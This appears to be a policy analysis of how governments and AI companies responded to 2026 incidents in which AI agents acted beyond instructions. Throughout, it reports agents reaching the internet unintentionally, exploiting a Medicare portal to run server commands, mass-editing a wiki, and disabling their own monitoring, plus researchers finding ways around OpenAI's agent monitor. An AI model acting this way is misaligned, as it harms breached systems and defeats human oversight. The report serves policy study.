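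- A *control incident* occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and thereby compromises the rules, controls or security measures its operator had set to limit the task or keep humans in charge.
- A *control near miss* is an event that stopped short of this but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

An event can count as a control incident even if it affects nobody outside the company. By this definition, OpenAI had one in late May, when an agent in a training run reached the internet without the company intending it. OpenAI could have classified the event this way without waiting for a victim or deciding whether the agent had been deceptive. A near miss might be an agent that finds a way out of its test environment but is stopped before using it.

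The definition excludes cases in which an attacker is the main cause, such as when an agent follows instructions that someone hid on a web page. The distinction is sensible for engineers, but the company will usually decide what the main cause was. The federal breach bill that data brokers favoured had much the same weakness.

The guidance also asks companies to keep logs that nobody can alter undetected, reconstruct what their agents did, look for the root cause and strengthen their controls before restarting. Companies can share the results with the three agencies. Hoefer points out that a frank report would also be very useful to someone suing the company. The Hawley-Murphy bill would worsen this conflict, because a developer facing more liability risks more by describing its mistakes in writing. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some reports. That might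 work for near misses, but hardly for an event as recognisable as the Hugging Face break-in.

### Outages, an election and a federal floor

Between November 11 and 17, a series of technology failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA, and a network fault grounded flights across the country. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the government and the companies had found no evidence of a link between the failures or of a cyberattack. On November 18, DiMolfetta reported in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (2026) on a proposal for a new board and on separate proposals to put safeguards on federal agencies' own AI agents. The outages helped the idea of a board even though they were only loosely connected to it, as has happened with other ideas after many disasters.

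A review board could be useful even without the power to make rules, as the NTSB was when it reconstructed the Uber crash. Investigators of AI agents would need similar access to developers' logs.

The November elections changed the prospects for preemption, because Democrats won a majority in the next House of Representatives. As introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a revised version with what she calls "floor preemption", which would leave in place any state law that protects people better than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast reported ten days later that the full text was still not public.

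On the same day, three other House members, Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah, published the outline of a second bill, the SAFE AI Act. The bill would require safety plans and incident reports, with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop a dangerous model. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs refers to models that "hack other companies' systems" and calls the bill "a floor – not a ceiling". Targeted News Service carried the sponsors' announcement of a discussion draft on December 2.

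Neither bill is likely to pass before the current Congress ends in early January, when every unfinished bill expires. Sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. Four and a half months is short compared with the time Congress took to act after earlier disasters, which was eight months for the elixir deaths and seventeen for the Exxon Valdez spill. But both of those laws passed in the Congress that was sitting when the disaster happened.

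The new House will probably be more supportive of binding rules, but a bill must also pass the Senate and get either the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Preemption of state laws was the main benefit of a federal law for the industry. Under a bill that sets only a federal minimum, companies would take on national duties and still face stricter state laws, so they have less reason to help it pass. Disagreement over preemption has helped delay a self-driving car law since 2017. If it does the same here, the state reporting laws, including a definition that may not cover a break-in like the one in July, will stay in place unless the Justice Department's challenges succeed.

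## The Medicare portal breach and the responses of Australia, Britain and the EU

In June 2026, a few weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, an OpenAI agent got into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent took no patient records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor. But by November his government had promised to create an AI safety regulator, require developers to report incidents and fine those that break the rules, though none of these measures is law yet. The White House had made no comparable promise after the Hugging Face break-in.

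### Ninety-seven days

OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of a public model, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. The agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a federal statistics agency. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service between about 4 and 5 a.m. on June 19 in Canberra (June 18 UTC).

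Anyone can request reports through the service's public interface. The agent found it could also use the interface to run other commands on the server, without an account or password. It read parts of the program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. It also retrieved statistics that Medicare had not published. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached personal information or login details, deleted anything, or kept a way back in. The government says that medical histories, individual claims and bank details were safe.

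The public learned of the breach 97 days later.

| Period (Australian dates) | Days | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 to August 12 | 54 | OpenAI had not yet recorded the breach |
| August 12 to September 10 | 29 | OpenAI knew but did not tell Australia |
| September 10 to 19 | 9 | The warning had not reached the prime minister's office |
| September 19 to 24 | 5 | The prime minister's office knew, but the public did not |

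OpenAI found the breach while searching old training and test runs after the Hugging Face incident. It delayed telling the Australian government because it wanted to give a full account, according to *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026). Early in September, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles travelled to California to meet OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other technology leaders about working together on AI. By then, OpenAI's security team had known about the breach for at least three weeks.

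The company finally emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency behind Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public. The message arrived at 2:42 a.m., but nobody noticed it until a routine check the following afternoon. Albanese announced the breach on September 24, Australian time. He said only that no personal information "is believed to have been accessed at this stage", as SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported.

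A rule requiring OpenAI to report within 72 hours of discovery would have cut the 29 days to three. As with the false tip to the Philadelphia police, it would not have shortened the earlier delay. Naming an office to receive such reports might have saved most of the nine days after the email.

OpenAI disclosed the breach late but voluntarily, whereas Cruise had omitted the dragging from its account to regulators. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email. He also told the inquiry that OpenAI had learned to warn people even when its information was incomplete. By then the company had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian federal and state government websites.

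Kwon's admission exposes a gap in the usual reporting laws, which require the organisation that suffers an intrusion to report it. Australia already requires companies to disclose an intrusion within 72 hours, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). This rule does not help when the victim has not noticed the intrusion and only the developer has the logs.

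### What Australia has announced

Albanese's department led a rapid review of the breach, and on November 10 the government accepted all 18 of its recommendations. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the recommendation on reporting is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", so the government can accept it and later decide against mandatory reporting. Many headlines that day nevertheless presented mandatory reporting as settled.

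Albanese went further than the review, telling reporters that new legislation would require frontier developers to notify the government of incidents quickly and that a regulator would enforce this with "significant penalties". Incident reporting is therefore a firm political promise, while changes to the criminal law are still only an idea.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute and Office of AI | In operation; both older than the public news of the breach |
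| Rapid review | Finished; recommendations published, full report withheld |
| Mandatory incident reporting | Promised for a bill in 2027 |
| Safety regulator with power to penalise | Promised for the same bill |
| Independent evaluation of models | Promised for the same bill |
| Legal protection for companies that report | Under consideration |
| "Failure to prevent" offence | Under consideration |

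The promised duties would also require companies to manage serious risks, publish their safety frameworks and maintain security controls "across all stages of development and deployment", according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). Including development matters because the Medicare agent was internal, and rules that applied only from a product's release would not have covered it.

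The review also asked the government to consider protecting companies that report incidents and near misses. It suggested following Australia's "limited use" rules, which restrict what officials may do with information companies give them about a cyber attack. This would ease the problem Hoefer described in the American guidance, that a frank report helps whoever wants to sue, but how much depends on whether the protection covers private lawsuits as well as action by regulators.

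The most unusual idea is the "failure to prevent" offence, under which a company would commit a crime if it was responsible for developing a model that engaged in harmful conduct and had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors would not need to prove intent, which Ohm identified as an obstacle under American hacking laws. Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024, which makes a company liable for a bribe an associate pays for its benefit unless it can show it had adequate procedures to stop such payments.

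It is unclear whether this offence would have covered the Medicare breach. A court would have to decide whether reading program files and unpublished statistics counts as harm, and then whether running an agent on the open internet without its usual safeguards was reasonable. Albanese did not answer directly when asked whether the breach would have violated the proposed laws. OpenAI will not face criminal penalties for the breach.

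Australia also has to find people who can carry out the independent assessments, which are to be done by the AI Safety Institute. *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (Pearlman, 2026) reported calls in September to give the institute and the Office of AI more money and staff. After the November announcement, the head of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked, "Where are those people in the plan?"

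The government has not published the full review, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason. Marles said the review "makes clear that we have really good cybersecurity protections in place right now", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). That claim is hard to reconcile with a government portal that ran a stranger's instructions without asking for a password. Without the full review, outsiders can't check the claim or tell whether the 18 recommendations address everything the reviewers found.

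### The bill that was already coming

Australia was planning an AI law before anyone outside OpenAI knew about the breach. On July 16, *New Australian Standards for AI promise creative protections and datacentre rules* (Gupta, 2026) described national standards that the government expected to legislate early in 2027. Large data centres would have to pay for their own new power supply and use water efficiently, and AI companies could not train models on Australian creative works without giving the artists control. The government said it would set out its consumer safety priorities separately in the following weeks.

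The breach therefore added safety duties to a bill that was mainly about electricity and copyright. Congress did much the same in 1938, when it responded to the elixir deaths by adding drug approval to a bill about other things. An existing bill already has assigned officials and a place in the government's timetable, so new duties can move faster in it than in a separate bill. But a dispute over the data centre or copyright provisions could also delay incident reporting, even if the dispute has nothing to do with it.

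### Why Canberra went further than Washington

Members of Congress introduced two bills within two days of learning who had broken into Hugging Face, while the Australian government took nearly seven weeks after Albanese's disclosure to say what it would do. But an American bill may have no support beyond its sponsors, whereas the Australian prime minister committed his government to legislating.

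Medicare's standing is one possible reason for Australia's response. It is among the country's most prized institutions and nearly everyone uses it, which Pearlman gives as part of the reason the story dominated the Australian news. A company that hosts AI models means much less to most Americans. But Medicare's standing explains the news coverage better than the policy, because the American incidents also involved federal agencies and the White House did not propose a statute in response.

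The late disclosure probably influenced what Australia promised more than its decision to act. Ministers could explain a three-month delay to voters more easily than a fault in a reporting interface. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* quotes Tony Burke, the minister for home affairs and cyber security, as saying that a mandate would ensure that reporting "occurs immediately". Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament they would welcome a reporting law, and acknowledged that telling victims was currently up to them. In Washington, late disclosure by Anthropic led only to a task force's statement that developers "must" report.

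OpenAI is also foreign, and Australia has no frontier developer of its own, so the argument that rules would make the country fall behind China is weaker there. The government had already refused to exempt OpenAI and Anthropic from copyright law and had banned children under 16 from social media, over American objections. Henry Fraser, a technology law researcher in Queensland, told Reuters that ministers either did not expect a backlash from the United States or had decided that local concern about AI mattered more.

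Being tough on a foreign company still puts investment at risk. Economists expect Australia's data centre construction to be worth A$150 billion by 2030, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have local partners waiting for approval to build. Those approvals also give Australian governments some leverage, a little like the leverage California's permits gave it over Cruise, but they cover buildings and power supplies, not what an agent does once it is running.

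Both countries had texts or plans ready, so preparation alone cannot explain the difference. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft was more detailed on AI safety than anything Australia had announced. But the Australian plan, unlike theirs, had the backing of a government that could set the date.

The number of people who can block a law seems to me the better explanation, though an incomplete one. An American AI bill must survive the Senate, a possible veto and the dispute over preemption. Albanese's Labor Party has a large majority in the Australian House of Representatives but needs votes from the Greens or the opposition in the Senate, so passage is likely but not certain. Two countries and two breaches are too few to separate these causes reliably, and Britain shows that a government with few obstacles may still choose to wait.

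### Britain waits

A British government with a majority in the House of Commons can pass almost any law, since the House of Lords can delay most bills but not stop them. In July 2024 the Labour government promised to place requirements on the developers of the most powerful AI models. It had not published a bill by the end of 2025, and its response to the agent incidents of 2026 has been watchful.

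Britain's main instrument is the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models and studies how their safeguards fail. Australia is only starting to build that kind of expertise. However, the institute generally tests models only with developers' agreement, and it cannot fine a company or stop a release. It also had its own containment failure in 2026, which suggests that these tests are hard for anyone to run safely. Studying AI before regulating it has some merit when nobody yet knows which rules work, but a government that does this risks having no bill ready when the public wants one.

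British ministers did act quickly on a different AI scandal. Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X got Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn ordinary photographs of women and children into sexualised images. Parliament had made it a crime in 2025 to create intimate images of adults without their consent, but the government had not yet brought the offence into force. It did so within weeks of the scandal. Ministers did not need to pass a new law, and the victims could recognise themselves in the pictures.

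### What the EU's reporting duties cover

The European Union had already passed the kind of law that Australia is promising. Its AI Act of 2024 creates two duties to report "serious incidents". Makers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit, normally have 15 days to tell a national authority. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must inform the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". This second duty has applied since August 2025.

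An incident is serious under the act if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A European version of the Medicare breach would probably meet none of these conditions. Nobody was hurt, the portal kept working, and the agent apparently saw no personal data. The definition avoids one flaw of the American state laws, because officials don't have to decide whether a model deceived its developer. But it applies only after harm has occurred, so it excludes most near misses.

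A code of practice that accompanies the act comes closer, telling developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days of learning about it. Someone would still have to decide whether a breach this small was "serious". The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it.

The act's second gap for agents is that it generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. This may cover the Medicare and Hugging Face agents, which were both internal. However, the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the European Commission expects developers of the largest models to manage risks throughout development. It is unclear how this applies to a research model that nobody intends to sell. The high-risk rules would not settle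 the question either, because they apply to listed uses, and looking up medical spending is not one of them.

### A ban and a delay in one law

In November 2025, before the Grok scandal, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU technology law. Companies had complained that the technical standards they needed were not ready. After the scandal, lawmakers amended the package to ban "nudification" apps, which make sexual images of real people without their consent.

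The resulting amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, as the National Law Review reported, six days before the first high-risk duties were due.

| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on nudification apps | None | December 2, 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

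The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and the European Commission confirmed in December that the ban had begun to apply. A binding rule followed the scandal in less than a year. Like the free credit freezes after the Equifax breach, the ban passed as part of a law that gave industry something it wanted.

The scandal did not stop legislators from delaying the high-risk duties. Few companies will publicly defend software that digitally undresses strangers, and a ban places little burden on legitimate developers. The high-risk duties, however, require risk assessments, records and human oversight from many ordinary businesses, and the people they would protect mostly don't know they need protection. An applicant rejected by a faulty program may never learn that a program was involved. Legislators could therefore ban the undressing software and delay the high-risk duties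 in the same vote.

The case for waiting was reasonable, because companies cannot easily comply with standards that do not exist yet. But delay also gives opponents time to undo a reform. The EPA repealed most of the chemical safety rules before their deadlines arrived, and European companies now have another 12 to 16 months to ask for repeal. The agent incidents came too late to affect the deal. Lawmakers had finished negotiating before OpenAI admitted to the Hugging Face break-in, and Australia did not learn of the Medicare portal breach until September.

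## What AI companies and their customers changed

AI companies could change their own practices without new laws. After the incidents of 2026, they disclosed failures, gave outsiders access and called for slower AI development, then released stronger models in November. Most of these measures are only a few months old, so the best way to judge whether they will last is to look at who can check them and whether the company can drop them at will.

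### OpenAI's case reports and monitoring

In August, OpenAI promised to isolate its test environments, restrict agents' internet access and control access to its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* adds that the company would use more computing power to check its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble.

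OpenAI began publishing regular case reports in mid-September. It released the first six under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a new process for reporting safety issues inside the company. By October 16 OpenAI had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June. It rated two of the latest four "critical", but had taken months to discover and disclose them, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026).

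Outsiders can't tell how complete the list is. Researchers documented OpenAI agents' activity on a German-language coding wiki, where the agents had reportedly made over 15,000 edits. OpenAI had known about the activity for weeks. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes the company as saying it chose not to disclose the case because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared". Anyone trying to work out whether a type of failure is becoming more common needs to see similar cases, even if omitting them might spare readers some fatigue.

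The evidence on monitoring is better because outsiders tested OpenAI's system. In three weeks, two researchers, one from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research, found several ways around the system OpenAI was using in July to monitor its internal agents (METR, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, October 2026). When they started, OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI wrote in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) that it now monitors every such run and every evaluation for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

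That change repairs a specific gap, which is more than most promises after a disaster do, but it may still not be enough. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) that agents had twice treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring.

### Anthropic's suspension of internet access

On October 9, Anthropic announced in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that it had suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The measure directly addresses the failure, since an agent without internet access cannot submit a visa form or a false police tip.

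The suspension also makes the tests less realistic, because customers will connect the finished agent to live websites and a developer needs to know how it behaves there. Anthropic therefore has a good reason to restore access eventually. Unless a safer arrangement replaces the old one, the suspension will have been a brief retrenchment.

### Evaluators with company laptops

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 12, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a more lasting change. Anthropic would give outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access to check whether it kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman said "we will do the same".

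Anthropic began giving METR employees access to its internal AI tools on October 15. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes a team of six with company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, and mentions early discussions with Hugging Face.

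Three weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR had kept the right to disclose the removal, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement where a second opinion would be most useful.

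A month before the team moved in, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Gyges argues that METR has too few people, and METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. An accountant would generally have a conflict of interest in auditing someone they had lived with or dated. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

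The flat no goes too far, given what METR helped to find at OpenAI. The objection about authority is harder to answer. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors over an unwelcome finding. Anthropic also still chooses who tests its models, and White reports that the company decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to Britain's AI Security Institute.

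### The calls for a slower pace

In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a group of determined agents would do. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable group that behaved no better could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were so weak that researchers could learn little from them about controlling stronger ones, but he argued that even an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

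The break-in strengthened views Amodei already held. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he had compared political institutions to a tree in *The Lord of the Rings* that takes a day to say hello.

Altman agreed within hours. Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the direction, so the heads of four leading developers publicly favoured going slower. Four days after the essay, TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* noted that none of the companies had named a model it would delay.

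Anthropic did so on November 30. It had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) lists the other steps. Anthropic paused general releases of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests. It also began moving more than 100 technical staff to safety work, including some of its most senior people in model development. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on better ones.

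Amodei wrote that no particular incident had caused the delay, a point Ortutay (2026) repeats in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The delay is therefore weak evidence that the summer's failures changed Anthropic's plans, though the September essay leaves little doubt that they affected Amodei's thinking.

The other developers issued appeals the same day. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman, proposes limiting how capable AI may become relative to people and requiring proof of adequate safeguards before each new threshold. Hassabis endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes only Anthropic as accompanying its appeal with a delay of its own.

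Downes (2026), in a commentary on *People must remain in control of the future*, considers OpenAI's proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. It refers to perplexity as a measure of progress. Perplexity ordinarily measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means that the model's uncertainty about the next word is, on average, equivalent to a choice among eight equally likely words. Perplexity would be easy to check, but it is a poor indicator of whether an agent will break into a server.

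| Measure | Date in 2026 | Who can check it | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's case reports | From September 16 | OpenAI, or outsiders who find an agent's traces | In use |
| OpenAI's monitoring of all training runs of its top models | October | METR and Redwood tested the earlier system | In use, according to OpenAI |
| Anthropic's suspension of internet access in tests | October 9 | Anthropic | Unclear |
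| Employee-like access at Anthropic | From October 15 | METR, subject to redaction | In use |
| Employee-like access at OpenAI | Promised in September | Depends on the terms | Unclear |
| Anthropic's pause in general releases | Announced November 30 | Anyone, since releases are public | In effect |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Announced November 30 | Anthropic | In effect, as an experiment |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Announced November 30 | Anthropic | In effect until at least January |

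### What did not slow

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, three weeks before it announced the delay. The research group Epoch AI gave it a record 174 on an index that combines many benchmarks, up from 169 for the previous leader. In September, Epoch had found that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, a five-point gain takes roughly four months, and the best score rises about 1.6 points in six weeks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, and by November 17 Epoch judged it roughly tied with Fable.

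The companies also gave agents more of their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that the company's agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks staff gave them in October, up from 23 percent in March. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for progress in its Gemini models the day before Hassabis called for human control.

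A dispute over safety staff broke out inside OpenAI while it was publishing its case reports. On October 9 the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its rules for handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) reports that Korbak was told the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

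Nobody can judge the accusation of rule-breaking without seeing the investigation. A researcher acting in good faith can still mishandle real company secrets. But outside evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look, and employees may say less after seeing three colleagues dismissed. The dismissals did not stop METR, one of those evaluators, from publishing its criticism of OpenAI's monitoring 13 days later.

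### The executives who refused

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejected a coordinated slowdown. He argued that every developer already has the "responsibility and incentive" to train its models safely, and that companies face "significant liability" if their models cause harm (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, said market forces were enough and "we don't need any new laws". Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed deliberate pacing and embedded evaluators but objected to a handful of companies controlling the effort.

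Zuckerberg's point about liability would be stronger if Congress had settled who pays when an agent breaks into someone else's system. Huang's company sells the chips developers use to train models, so he has a commercial reason to oppose a slowdown.

### Customers, investors and insurers

Huang's claim depends on customers punishing unsafe developers, but what customers did after July is much less clear than what developers did. A business has little reason to announce that it has taken away an agent's password or required an employee to approve the agent's payments, and even less reason to announce that it has relaxed such a rule. A survey taken after the break-in could not show by itself whether the break-in changed customers' behavior, because many companies would have been tightening their controls anyway. Researchers would also need matching answers from before July, and a later survey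 to show whether paused projects had resumed.

Nadella has advised customers to treat an advanced AI model like a powerful employee who might make mistakes or be compromised, and to make sure an authorised person can always stop it in the middle of a task, according to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (October 2026). It is unclear how many have followed this advice.

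Anthropic's disclosure of its models' behaviour on government websites did not put investors off. Six weeks later, on November 19, the company joined the stock market after raising $81 billion in the largest public offering on record. The sale suggests that a few embarrassing incidents without large losses do a developer little harm, much as Home Depot's customers kept shopping there after its data breach. It does not prove that investors ignore safety, since some may have bought the shares partly because they trust Anthropic's caution.

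Insurers could press companies more steadily than customers do. If an insurer refused to cover losses from payments that no employee had approved, the policyholder would have a reason to keep requiring approval after news coverage faded. The insurer could ask about the requirement again at each renewal. But excluding all losses caused by agents would give the policyholder less guidance on which controls to adopt.

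### Why one company's pause is hard to keep

A company gains from pausing alone only if

B > C + L

where B is what the pause is worth to the company, C is its direct cost in idle staff and computers, and L is the business it loses to rivals that carry on. Much of the benefit of a safer model goes to other people, so B is often small. L can be large. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. For a company three months ahead, six weeks is nearly half its lead.

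Amodei calls his answer to this the "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice drew them to Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. In the inequality, good practice raises B because it attracts staff and buyers.

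The autumn's events partly support him. OpenAI promised embedded evaluators almost immediately after Anthropic did, but six desks and some laptops cost a large company very little. More demanding measures have spread less readily. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before using a new model to build the next one, while Amodei wants Congress to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days. The difference may reflect how long Anthropic thinks it can wait if its competitors don't.

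Employees also put pressure on AI companies. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many staff at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely, and that some want to stop training new ones. Skilled researchers are hard to replace, so a company may listen to them sooner than to an outside critic. That pressure lasts only while they feel free to disagree, so the OpenAI dismissals matter beyond the three people involved.

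Musk has suggested that competitors review each other's new models for a week or two, since they have the expertise and a motive to find faults. But they also have a motive to delay each other's launches and copy what they see. Anthropic removed evidence from METR's assessment to keep it from other developers, so it is very unlikely to show them that evidence directly.

Voluntary measures are therefore most likely to last if they cost little, if outsiders can see a breach, or if staff, customers or insurers insist on them. OpenAI's monitoring has a reasonable chance of lasting because it also protects the company from its own agents. The pretraining delay has none of these advantages. Amodei says Anthropic will extend it if progress by January is unsatisfactory, but Anthropic decides what counts as satisfactory.

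### Common rules and self-interest

A rule that binds every developer removes most of L, because no rival can carry on while one company waits. This is the companies' main argument for legislation. Amodei wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". He had already conceded in September that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law limits what rivals may agree to. Under his proposals, companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, admit licensed testers and embedded evaluators, and accept limits on how fast AI may improve AI. The government could block a model whose safeguards had not kept up with its abilities.

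A national law would still not cover foreign rivals, so waiting would put American developers at some disadvantage even if Congress bound all of them equally. White reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called the September proposals "fearmongering" and that China has no plans to slow down.

Critics suspect that the companies want rules that suit themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic was in the lead and preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. A leading company would welcome a slowdown that kept it ahead. David Sacks applies his argument about the cost of safety rules to Amodei's plan, which he calls "regulatory capture", and says the plan would not work for businesses that make many small custom models.

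The FRONTIER Act would exempt small developers from audits, and exemptions of this kind would meet much of Sacks's objection. But safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and alter. Karpf's objection applies less well to Anthropic's self-imposed delay, because that gives rivals time to catch up. But outsiders have only Anthropic's word that it had planned to start training in November, and the timing of the announcement would have been ideal for a company that wanted to look responsible before Congress took up AI legislation again.

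## Public attitudes before and after the incidents

Most Americans wanted tighter control of AI before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and polls taken afterwards found much the same. Worry about AI is widespread but rarely decides how people vote. In the November 2026 midterm elections, it showed up mostly as opposition to the data centres that run AI.

### Did the break-in change opinion?

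The best comparison comes from Quinnipiac University polls that have repeatedly asked whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds* reports that 55 percent of 1,397 adults expected more harm in March 2026, up from 44 percent a year earlier. By late September the break-in and Amodei's call for a slower pace had been in the news, yet Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put the figure at 53 percent.

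The margin of error for a change between two separate polls is larger than the margin for either one:

m = √(m₁² + m₂²)

If each poll is accurate to within 3 points, the change between them is accurate only to within about 4.2 points. The two-point fall may therefore be chance, and the true figure may even have risen by a point or two. But it did not rise by anything close to the previous year's 11 points.

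Opinion on data centres had moved much more, and earlier. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers two surveys of largely the same people, the first in February and March and the second ending on July 19, two days before OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in. Opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 49 to 61 percent overall, and from 39 to 54 percent among Republicans. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65 to 68 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval for that change runs from a fall of 2.1 points to a rise of 7.2, so it may not have changed.

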